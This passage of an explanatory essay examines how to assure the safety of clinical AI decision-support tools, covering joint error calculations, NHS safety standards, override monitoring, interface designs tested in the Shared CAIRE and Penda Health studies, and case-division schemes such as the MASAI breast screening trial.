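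That is a modest improvement, and the comparison with doctors may make the software look better than it is. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors probably had good reasons for some of the "dangerous" doses. For instance, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure, and the records probably included some dying patients whose low pressure doctors had chosen not to treat. The researchers also found that doctors more often left low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, which may have been sensible.

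The retrained software's estimated benefit was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and zero for the doctors. The new figure is lower partly because the new score subtracts the penalties. But the original figure is hard to believe. If the score still added 100 points for survival and subtracted 100 for death, 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived.

The list of hazards also depends on accurate records. The man in the earlier sepsis case had received two litres of fluid that staff recorded only on paper. If his electronic record showed nine litres of accumulated fluid instead of the true 11, he would fall below the ten-litre threshold, and a large dose of fluid would pass as safe. A doctor who examined him might catch this error, which retraining the software cannot fix. Festor and colleagues name other hazards that a finished system would have to cover, including giving fluid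 to patients with heart failure or fluid on the lungs.

Once engineers have listed the hazards, they need to make claims about how clinicians will respond to them. Suppose a hospital wants the four dangerous doses to reach patients at no more than 1% of decision points. Suppose also that doctors would order one themselves at 0.5% of the points where the software's advice was safe. If the software recommends a dangerous dose at 1.9% of the points, and doctors accept a share *a* of those recommendations, the requirement is

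0.019*a* + 0.981 × 0.005 ≤ 0.01

This gives a maximum of about 27% for *a*, so the safety case would have to include the claim that doctors reject nearly three quarters of the dangerous recommendations. That claim is testable, unlike "the clinician makes the final decision".

Engineers would probably need separate claims for different kinds of advice. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports how five clinicians responded to a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI advice on the first dose of fluid and the choice of antibiotic, but more open to it on continuing fluids and the choice of vasopressor. Five people can't show what clinicians in general would do, but a single acceptance rate might hide this sort of difference.

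The evidence for these claims has to come from clinicians using the system. The simulated ward described earlier was a good way to gather it, because the researchers knew which advice was unsafe and no patient was at risk. Doctors may be more careful in a simulation than at the end of a night shift, so engineers would also need observations from real wards. Running the software in shadow mode, where doctors don't see its advice, can reveal its errors but not how doctors respond to them.

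The 2022 assessment had no evidence of this kind. It compared the software alone with doctors alone, and the researchers left field testing for later. Festor and colleagues call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself". It is a useful part of a safety case for the AI Clinician, but that case still lacks the part about clinicians and the plan for monitoring them.

### How the NHS divides the work

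In England, two standards divide responsibility for clinical safety. DCB0129 applies to software manufacturers and DCB0160 to the hospitals, GP practices and other care providers that use the software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions are 4.2 and 3.2 respectively. Both date from 2018, when NHS England extended the standards to medical devices.

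DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risks from medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 where it applies, because NHS England considers that ISO 14971 doesn't fully cover DCB0129's requirements. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the system on its wards.

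This division suits the joint error formula fairly well. The manufacturer can best measure how often the software is wrong, while the hospital can find out how its own clinicians respond. But each needs the other's results. A hospital can't plan for errors that the manufacturer hasn't described, and a manufacturer that assumes clinicians will check carefully needs to know if the hospital has one doctor for 30 patients.

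Habli, Sujan and Lawton want clinicians to ask suppliers about the safety of using an AI system, as well as the safety of the AI itself. They recommend that hospitals use BS 30440, a British standard for validating healthcare AI, to demand auditable evidence. They warn that a CE mark, which shows that a device meets the regulations, doesn't guarantee safety in a particular hospital.

Sources differ on the legal force of the two NHS standards. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells hospitals that following the guidance is legally required. But the review explains that, for now, organisations must only "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards, in force from July 2025, and extended the law in February 2026 to allow it to cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects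 to use these powers in future versions of the standards.

The standards also need updating for AI. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep compulsory standards, but they identified gaps, including AI governance and how complex systems interact. They also wanted better monitoring after a system enters use. NHS England accepts that the current standards don't adequately address the risks of newer technologies such as AI. It consulted on changes until 11 September 2026, and said it would publish the responses and its proposed approach afterwards.

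### Keeping the safety case up to date

Habli and colleagues wanted a dynamic safety case because a static one can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Clinicians may become complacent, or they may learn to recognise the system's mistakes. Radiologists using the pulmonary embolism software described earlier rejected far fewer of its flags by the second year, so a safety case based on their early behaviour would have been wrong by then.

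The software's performance can change too, for instance when the hospital starts to treat different kinds of patients or the manufacturer retrains the model, and clinicians may not notice. The readers in the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues had previously used the prompts on cases where the software missed roughly 30% of the cancers. In the new cases it missed two thirds. Ten of the 20 readers later filled in a questionnaire, and four thought the proportion of missed cancers was the same as before. Five found the prompts more useful because fewer of them were distracting.

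Dynamic assurance means rechecking the claims in the safety case while the system is in use, and deciding in advance what to do if they prove false. Suppose one claim is that clinicians accept no more than 20% of the system's wrong recommendations. In the first three months, reviewers find 20 wrong recommendations, of which clinicians accepted three. A year later, they find another 20, of which clinicians accepted 12. If the system is still wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians still reject 2% of its correct advice, the joint error has risen from 3.3% to 7.8%. The hospital might then restrict the system to experienced clinicians, or switch it off until it understands what has changed.

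Rare errors are much harder to monitor. A system that is wrong in 0.5% of 2,000 annual cases produces ten wrong recommendations a year. If clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice doubled from 15% to 30%, the number accepted would rise from one or two a year to three, a change that nobody could distinguish from chance. Hospitals could combine their data, but only if their clinicians use the system in similar ways. They could also repeat simulations with known errors, which would measure the change faster but under artificial conditions.

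Somebody also has to know which recommendations were wrong, and this is rarely possible for sepsis doses. The four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined can help. A hospital can look for recommendations to give the highest dose of fluid to a patient who already has too much, even if it doesn't know the ideal dose.

### What override rates show

Hospitals can monitor how often clinicians override the system more easily than anything else, because this requires only the recommendation and the clinician's decision, both of which the software can record. But the override rate doesn't show whether clinicians are overriding the right recommendations.

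In the first row of the joint error table, 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and clinicians reject 85 of them. They also reject 18 of the 900 correct ones, so the override rate is 10.3% and the joint error is 3.3%. Clinicians who rejected 10.3% of the recommendations at random would catch only about ten of the 100 errors and reject about 93 correct recommendations, so their joint error would be about 18%.

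If a hospital's override rate fell from 10.3% to around 6%, the change would be just as ambiguous. If clinicians start accepting 60% of the wrong advice, as in the second row, the override rate falls to 5.8% and the joint error rises to 7.8%. If the developers instead halve the system's errors and clinicians remain as careful as before, the override rate falls to 6.2% and the joint error falls to about 2.7%.

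Override rates also exclude errors of omission. If a system fails to flag a patient with sepsis and the nurse takes no action, there is no recommendation to override, so the hospital's override rate is the same as if the patient had been healthy. When the system recommends doses, the hospital must also decide how large a change counts as an override. A doctor who gives slightly less fluid than the software suggested may be rounding the figure or may seriously doubt it.

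Override rates are still a useful reason to investigate. A sudden drop after a software update needs explaining, as does a doctor who never overrides the system on a ward where colleagues override one recommendation in ten. To find out whether the decisions were right, the hospital would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of cases. The sample should include accepted recommendations and patients for whom the system made no recommendation, because reviewing only the overrides would miss every error that clinicians accepted.

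### Whether assurance in isolation is impossible

Habli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it becomes "impossible to assure the system in isolation". They were right if they meant that testing the software alone cannot show that patients will be safe. The first two rows of the joint error table illustrate this.

But evidence about the software is still necessary, because the joint error can't be calculated without knowing how often the system is wrong. The system's error rate also sets an upper limit on how many wrong decisions its bad advice can cause. If a system is wrong in one case in 1,000, clinicians who accept all of its mistakes will be misled in at most 0.1% of cases. If it is wrong in one case in ten, they could be misled in anywhere from none to 10% of cases, depending on how often they accept its mistakes, so their behaviour matters much more. Clinicians may also make mistakes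 by rejecting good advice, which no test of the software would reveal.

Habli has since taken a similar view. In a 2024 article, he, Sujan and Lawton wrote that strong model performance is necessary but not sufficient for safe clinical use. He also co-wrote the AI Clinician's safety assessment, which consists largely of evidence about the software in isolation.

An alternative to assessing the components separately is a clinical trial of clinicians with and without the system. This tests the clinician and system together, and would show whether patients did better on average. But Strigini and colleagues point out that a trial can't always reproduce ordinary practice. Trials of breast screening software, for example, often include a far higher proportion of cancers than screening does, because otherwise they would take too long. In their worked example, difficult cancers made up 20% of the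 cancers in the trial but 10% in ordinary screening. The reader and the software together missed 23.5% of cancers in the trial, and the researchers calculated that they would miss 18.9% in ordinary screening. They could do this only because they knew the separate error rates for easy and difficult cancers.

The same approach can predict the effect of a small change to the software if clinicians keep responding to it as before. A larger change might alter their behaviour, and then someone has to measure that behaviour again.

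The 2020 claim is strongest for systems like the AI Clinician. Reviewers can often establish whether a patient had cancer, so they can measure how often screening software is wrong. For sepsis doses, engineers can count clearly dangerous recommendations, but they cannot count the other mistakes. Until trials show how patients fare when doctors use such a system, even the first number in the joint error formula is largely a guess.

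## Changing what the system shows and when it shows it

Habli, Lawton and Porter were writing about software that recommends a dose, which the doctor then follows or doesn't. Developers could instead have the software show the relevant facts without a recommendation, withhold its advice until the doctor has entered a decision, or give advice only when that decision looks wrong. In all three designs, the doctor would still decide every case.

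Premise 1 is that the clinician either forms an independent opinion or does not, and no screen design can make that false. But a design might make an independent opinion quicker to form, or blind acceptance harder. A good design would take little of the clinician's time, prevent the clinician's errors, and leave the clinician understanding enough to answer for the decision.

### The "Greek oracle"

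When medical programs were still built by hand, developers were already criticising software that simply gives the doctor an answer. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that early developers had an over-ambitious model of what a diagnostic program should do, and that this was one reason so few doctors used the programs. In the oracle model, the doctor supplies the facts and waits for the answer.

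Their example was INTERNIST-1, a program Miller had helped build at the University of Pittsburgh, designed to diagnose illnesses across all of internal medicine. A single case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time, according to Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*. The doctor had to translate the patient's story into a vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type them in and watch the program slowly work through them. The team also realised that doctors facing a difficult case rarely lose all their diagnostic ability, so most needed help with part of the problem rather than a complete answer.

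The team's next program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools that answered narrower questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter a few puzzling findings. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top. The doctor chose the question and decided what to do with the answer.

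Modern software has mostly solved the time problem because it can read the electronic record itself. The other half of the criticism still applies to a system like the AI Clinician, which recommends a specific dose and leaves the doctor little to do except accept or replace it.

### Six models in simulated consultations

The Shared CAIRE project (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) compared this arrangement with the alternatives. Lawton, Porter, Habli and ten colleagues report the results in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (2025). The title refers to their worry that clinicians will turn off software they find burdensome. The MPS Foundation, which is linked to Medical Protection, funded the work.

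The researchers devised six models:

| Model | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Decides with the patient |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment | Accepts or replaces it after talking to the patient |
| 3. No recommendation | Shows risk figures, predictions and relevant facts from the record | Decides with the patient |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Shows the same kind of information and a recommendation | Decides with the patient |
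| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and sees the patient |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then gives the clinician the conversation, information and a recommendation | Reads this, talks to the patient and decides |

The researchers tested the models with 21 NHS clinicians, ranging from specialty trainees to consultants. The diabetes doctors had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and the obstetricians whether to advise a caesarean section. Each clinician worked through three cases in two hours, usually with a different model each time, and was interviewed after each case and at the end. Thirteen actors played the patients in 53 consultations. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its output in advance and building it into a mock-up of an electronic patient record.

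Each specialty had three cases. The software's recommendation agreed with clinical guidance in one case and conflicted with it in another. In the third, the right course was unclear and the software presented only one option. The software recommended a vaginal birth for one obstetric patient, even though she had a vertical scar from a very premature caesarean birth, which rules out a vaginal birth. A doctor who saw that recommendation with no supporting information said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot."

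Lawton and colleagues report that clinicians generally preferred Model 3, but don't say how many did. Clinicians liked having risk figures they would otherwise have had to look up, and one thought this would speed up her clinic considerably. They disliked getting a black-and-white answer to a complicated question, and they doubted that a recommendation could take account of factors such as a traumatic previous birth. Model 6 produced too much to read. Model 5 was supposed to save the most time but saved none, because every clinician who used it chose to see the patient anyway.

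All the clinicians said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. Clinicians who later reviewed the transcripts placed responsibility on the clinician in only 30 of 67 answers. These reviewers rated 10% of the consultations as below expectations and agreed with the outcome in 73%. The white paper gives the number of reviewers as 28 in one place and 27 in another.

The first of the white paper's seven recommendations is that AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations. The second is to withhold recommender systems until product liability law changes to let developers share liability for bad advice. The paper makes an exception for hospitals whose contracts require the developer to cover some of the loss. The other recommendations include training from the developer, with protected time to take it, and clear guidance that clinicians need not defer to the software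 when they disagree.

### How much the preference for Model 3 proves

The study is good evidence about how recommendations can make clinicians feel, but much weaker evidence about which model is safest. The software had no track record, so the clinicians couldn't learn how far to trust it. They were also seeing actors in an unhurried session, whereas a doctor with a full waiting room might well have signed off the chatbot's decision in Model 5.

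The cases probably made recommendations look bad too. Only one case in each specialty came with sound, complete advice, so a clinician who tried a model with recommendations was more likely than not to see poor advice. Each clinician also tried at most three of the six models, on different patients. A clinician who used Model 2 for the woman with the vertical scar and Model 3 for a straightforward case may have been comparing the advice rather than the designs.

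Peer review could have shown whether clinicians made better decisions with Model 3, but the white paper reports the quality ratings for all six models combined. The remaining evidence is stated preferences, and people can prefer a system that performs worse. Some of the breast-screening readers described earlier liked the prompts better when the software was missing more cancers.

The argument from liability is also separate from the argument about design. Making the developer liable won't improve a recommendation that leaves out what the patient wants. And a developer can be just as hard to sue over a wrong risk figure as over a wrong recommendation. Lawton and colleagues admitted in their 2024 paper on liability sinks that showing information instead of recommendations might not remove the clinician's liability. But they expected clinicians to be more comfortable accepting that liability,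 because doctors already weigh up information from several sources.

### Information can steer the decision too

A screen can favour one option even when it leaves out the recommendation. Suppose a woman who has had one caesarean is deciding how to give birth again. The screen shows her doctor that a vaginal birth carries a 1 in 200 risk of rupturing the uterus, but omits the risks that a second caesarean would create for later pregnancies. This makes vaginal birth look like the more dangerous option. The developer's choice of figures has partly shaped the doctor's judgement, and the doctor may not notice because there was no advice to question.

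The Shared CAIRE interviews show signs of this. One doctor felt like "a vessel to communicate the facts" after two consultations, one of which used Model 3. Another, also using Model 3, felt guilty and exposed when disagreeing with the output. The white paper warns hospitals that a diagnostic tool can become a recommender in practice if they link it to a protocol that dictates treatment.

The doctor still has to choose between checking the 1 in 200 figure, which takes time, and trusting it. But trusting a predicted risk is easier to justify than trusting a recommendation, because a hospital can compare predicted risks with what happened to past patients. It can't check in this way whether a woman should have a caesarean, because that depends partly on how she feels about the risks. A doctor who relies on a well-tested figure and reaches her own decision can also explain that decision to the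 patient.

It is much less certain whether information alone catches errors. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the AI's probabilities didn't help radiologists on average, but the patient's clinical history did. This suggests that software helps more by finding facts the clinician doesn't have than by offering a second interpretation of those they have already seen.

Removing the recommendation also removes a warning that the clinician may be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, most of the clinician's mistakes showed up as differences from the system's answer. Without that answer to compare against, a clinician who misreads the information gets no signal to look again.

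### Asking for the clinician's opinion first

Software can keep that signal and still protect the clinician's independence by hiding its advice until the clinician has entered a decision. The advice then can't anchor the clinician's first opinion, which is kept on record. The mock jurors described earlier were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

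Requiring doctors to enter their own decision before they see the system's recommendation saves no time on the decision, and it can fail without anyone noticing. A hurried doctor can type in the usual dose to unlock the recommendation, then switch to whatever appears. The record will look as if the doctor formed an independent opinion and then changed it, even though the doctor never formed one.

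When the clinician and the software disagree, Lawton and colleagues think the clinician is back in the original dilemma. They are largely right if the software shows only a rival answer and the clinician has nothing further to examine. But Miller describes a function in QMR for critiquing the doctor's own diagnosis. The doctor entered the diagnosis and the patient's findings, and the program listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient didn't have, and those the doctor hadn't mentioned and might usefully check next.

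The program could do this because each disease in its database had a profile in which every finding carried two scores. The first, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The second, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis (an inflammation of the liver), fever, vomiting and loss of appetite each scored 0 on the first scale, because they are too common in other illnesses to suggest the diagnosis, and 4 on the second, because most patients with the disease have them. A doctor who proposed this diagnosis for a patient with none of these findings would see all three listed as expected but absent.

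A list like this lets the doctor do more about a disagreement than choose a side. She can ask about the patient's appetite or order the missing test, and she can give her own reasons for whatever she decides. But the criticism starts from her diagnosis, so if she has overlooked the right disease altogether, the list will show that her diagnosis fits the findings poorly without suggesting a better one. In the 1980s doctors also had to type in all the findings. Software that reads the notes could now do this for them, though it would repeat any mistakes in the notes.

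Clinicians waste some effort reading even a good critique if it appears for every patient. In the example, the clinician and the system agreed about 780 of the 1,000 patients, and reading the advice changed nothing for them.

### Staying silent unless something looks wrong

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried showing advice mainly when the software finds a problem. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and treat patients of all ages. The first version of Penda's tool, AI Consult, gave feedback when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

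The second version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The software sends the notes so far to a language model, GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green shows as a tick. Yellow shows as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they need not follow the suggestion.

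Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions showed nothing when the check found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, and Penda added the green tick. The red alerts were appearing too often, so Penda also made them more lenient about incomplete histories.

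From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it, across 39,579 visits. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 39,849, but the two groups add up to the lower number.) A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

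The first two columns of figures in the table are derived from the paper's published results for March and April, which followed a one-month running-in period. The last two show how often the raters found an error when the software's final verdict was green or red. They include verdicts that the software recorded but didn't show to the clinicians without the tool.

| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Errors when the verdict was green | Errors when the verdict was red |
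|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 15% | 33% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 21% | 46% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 34% | 68% |

Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The treatment error rates look alarming partly because the raters counted failures such as not telling the patient when to come back.

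This is the best evidence so far against premise 2, that advice adds little once the clinician has an opinion. The clinicians had to write down a diagnosis before the software commented on it, and the comments still improved their decisions. The design accepts the first horn of the dilemma but makes the second opinion take little of the clinician's time. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, and most of the advice appears only when there is something to point out.

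The tool still interrupted many visits, though. The share of visits with the tool that triggered at least one red verdict at the first check fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end, so a clinician who saw 20 patients could expect red pop-ups with at least seven of them. Some clinicians also had to give up the habit of writing their notes after the patient had left, which Korom and colleagues call a major change in how they worked.

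A green tick is also weak reassurance. The raters found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits where the software flagged no concerns about the diagnosis, and for tests the colour was uninformative. A clinician who treats green as clearance will miss those errors, just as breast-screening readers dismissed cancers that their software hadn't marked.

### What made clinicians act on the alerts

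In the first month, clinicians who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer problems uncorrected than colleagues who never saw them. Treatment errors fell by about 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then sped up the software and had respected colleagues coach the other clinicians. Managers also showed each clinician how often they left a visit "in red" and how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits left in red fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those without it.

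The later results therefore reflect both the software and the campaign, and a hospital that bought only the software might get results closer to those of the first month. The campaign also risks teaching clinicians to defer to the software even when it is wrong. By the end, at least a tenth of the clinicians with the tool were leaving no visits in red. They may have been correcting real mistakes, or they may have learned that it was easier to make whatever change cleared the red. The raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits with a red verdict on the diagnosis, so a clinician who always defers is probably deferring too often.

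Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against this kind of pressure, which they say encourages "algorithmic deference". But Penda's experience suggests that clinicians may ignore good advice unless they are under some pressure to follow it. A fairer measure would be how often clinicians make the right decision after an alert. However, judging those decisions takes a panel of physicians, while a manager can count red alerts every day.

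Over the weeks, clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red verdicts at the first check, while the rate in the other group hardly changed. This could mean that they were learning from the tool, which is the opposite of deskilling, or that they had learned to write notes the software would pass. The main result is uncertain for a similar reason, because the raters saw only the notes. If the tool prompted a clinician to record an examination she would have done anyway, her score would have improved without any improvement in her patient's care.

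Patients' own reports don't establish whether the tool improved their recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call, and most illnesses in primary care improve within a week or so whatever the clinician does. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

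OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors work for OpenAI and ten work for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much these ties could have influenced the results, but researchers with no stake in the tool should repeat the study before other health systems rely on it.

They should also repeat it with different clinicians. If specialists made diagnostic errors in 5% of visits and the tool still prevented 16% of those errors, it would prevent one error in every 125 visits instead of one in 18. Each prevented error would then come with far more interruptions, which specialists would probably start to ignore.

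A clinician who writes her own diagnosis, reads the reason for an alert and then decides whether to change her mind can account for what she did. If she changes the prescription just to clear the pop-up, she has accepted the advice blindly, but only for that patient.

### Making the clinician stop and think

The system can also be designed to interrupt clinicians before they accept a recommendation. It might require them to type a reason, name one finding that counts against the recommendation, or confirm that they have examined the patient. In the earlier sepsis case, a question about swelling in the man's legs might have led the doctor to examine him at the bedside.

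A prompt can interrupt a habit at the moment it becomes dangerous. It also leaves a record of the doctor's reasons, which the patient's family can ask about later. If the prompt asks about a specific sign, the doctor can't answer honestly without looking.

But doctors don't have to answer honestly, and on a busy shift they may just type "agree" or tick the box. In Penda's first month, clinicians had to acknowledge every red alert but mostly carried on as before, partly because slow software delivered some alerts too late to be useful. Prompts also take time even when the advice is right. A 20-second question on each of 40 recommendations takes more than 13 minutes of a shift.

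When the prompt appears also matters. If the software asks for a reason only when the doctor rejects its advice, accepting is quicker, so the prompt encourages the blind acceptance it was meant to prevent. Asking only when she accepts encourages her to reject good advice.

That second effect can cancel the benefit. Take the system from the previous section that is wrong in 10% of cases, with clinicians who accept 60% of its wrong advice and reject 2% of its correct advice. Their decisions are wrong in 7.8% of cases. Suppose a prompt halves the share of wrong advice they accept, to 30%, but the extra doubt makes them reject 5% of the correct advice. The new error rate is

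0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 7.5%

The prompt caught half of the mistakes it targeted but barely changed the total, because correct recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. A general instruction to think again is likely to have this problem. A prompt that appears only for clearly dangerous advice, such as the highest dose of fluid for a patient who has already accumulated ten litres, would interrupt doctors far less often and give them a specific reason to doubt the software.

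## Dividing cases between the clinician and the system

Instead of redesigning the screen, a hospital can let the software decide some cases alone, so premise 1 no longer applies to them. A more cautious hospital can keep a clinician on every case but have fewer people check the ones that look safe.

### Giving each case to whoever is better at it

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system was right in 900 cases and the clinician in 850. Suppose the system gives a confidence score with each answer, and the score is high in 800 cases and low in 200.

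| | High confidence (800) | Low confidence (200) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 776 | 124 | 900 |
| Clinician decides | 704 | 146 | 850 |
| Software decides the first group, clinician the second | 776 | 146 | 922 |

Dividing the cases gives 22 more correct answers than using the software alone, and the clinician does a fifth of the work of judging every case. If the hospital hides the software's answers to her 200 cases from her, she can't accept them blindly.

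The software's low confidence alone is a poor reason to hand a case to the clinician, because she may find a blurred scan even harder to read. If she were right about only 120 of the 200 cases, dividing the cases would give 896 right answers, slightly fewer than using the software alone. The rule for deferring to the clinician therefore has to account for her past errors as well as the software's.

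CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learned such a rule from past cases, using the software's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each. It identified the scores at which clinicians had done better than the software, and passed new cases with those scores to a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for grading liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the model was better at early scarring. In tests, dividing the scans between them cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

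Such a rule goes out of date if the hospital hires less experienced radiologists or the developer changes the model. It also needs past cases with known answers, so it can't be used for sepsis doses.

### Choosing a threshold

Screening programmes can sort patients by risk instead. The software scores each scan for how likely it is to show disease, and clinicians give scans below a chosen threshold less attention or none. In a hypothetical programme, 60 of 10,000 scans show a cancer, and the software clears the lowest-scoring scans without a clinician reading them.

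| Scans cleared unread | Cancers among them | Scans left to read | Share of those with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| 8,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 2.8% |
| 9,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 3,000 readings and leaves four more cancers unread. The next step saves only 1,000 readings and leaves five more.

Where to stop depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. Suppose the programme is willing to spend 500 readings to find one cancer, and radiologists find 80% of the cancers on the scans they read. A scan is then worth reading if its chance of showing cancer is above

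1 / (500 × 0.8) = 0.25%

The 3,000 scans between the first and second rows have an average chance of cancer of 0.13%, so the programme should clear them. The next 1,000 have a chance of 0.5%, so a radiologist should read them. The programme would stop clearing scans at 8,000. Five cancers would be among those unread scans, one of which the radiologists would probably have missed anyway.

A software update can change how many cancers a fixed threshold misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a model that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Among cancers that screening had detected, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one. If a screening programme let the software clear every mammogram scoring 9 or less, it would miss about 65 of every 500 such cancers with the older version and about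 33 with the newer one.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on dividing cases comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

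*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. That implies 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. A review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, gives the measured reduction as 44.2% and also provides the detection rates in the table. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are diagnosed after a woman has a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of her last round.

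| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept a rise in interval cancers of up to 20%. The results rule out a rise of more than 18%, so the AI group narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

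The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Screening with AI found roughly 75 more cancers, but the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI, most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours that standard screening would have found a round later, and finding those earlier would be a benefit. Others may never have harmed the woman, but finding them raises sensitivity just as much. Lund University describes the extra cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with either explanation. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness were still needed.

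Even so, this is strong evidence that a programme can safely drop one of the two readers for most women. It doesn't support autonomous reading, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. That radiologist had to choose between judging independently and deferring to the AI, with no colleague to catch a mistake, and could have cleared low-scoring mammograms without examining them carefully. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened often enough to matter.

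Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to autonomous reading. The *Ten Years* review reports that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98). However, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus conference. Even in the "AI alone" results, therefore, the AI picked out the suspicious mammograms but did not decide which women to recall.

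Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in mammography screening, according to Lund University, as have other parts of Europe.

### Software that decides alone

Fully autonomous decisions are still rare in medicine. In 2018, the FDA authorised the diabetic eye disease system described earlier for use without a doctor interpreting the image. The system is only for adults with diabetes who have no diagnosis of the eye disease, and its only possible results are referral to a specialist or another test in a year.

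Prescribing is more contentious. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that autonomous AI care looked ready to expand quickly in Utah with little regulation. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March 2026 asked it to draft model laws against replacing physicians with AI in prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers".

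Some specialists want the opposite. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel have proposed licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. The FDA's August discussion paper also raised the idea of assessing generative AI devices the way physicians are assessed. A regulator could license a system only for certain tasks and withdraw the licence after serious errors, but would still have to say who pays damages.

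Axios says the question of who would be liable for AI errors is largely unaddressed. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that a radiologist who uses a tool to sort her queue is still responsible for missed findings. That is reasonable if she eventually reads every scan. But if the software clears a scan and she never receives it, it is hard to see what she did wrong, and a claim would have to be made against the hospital or the developer.

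### The argument for AI without physicians

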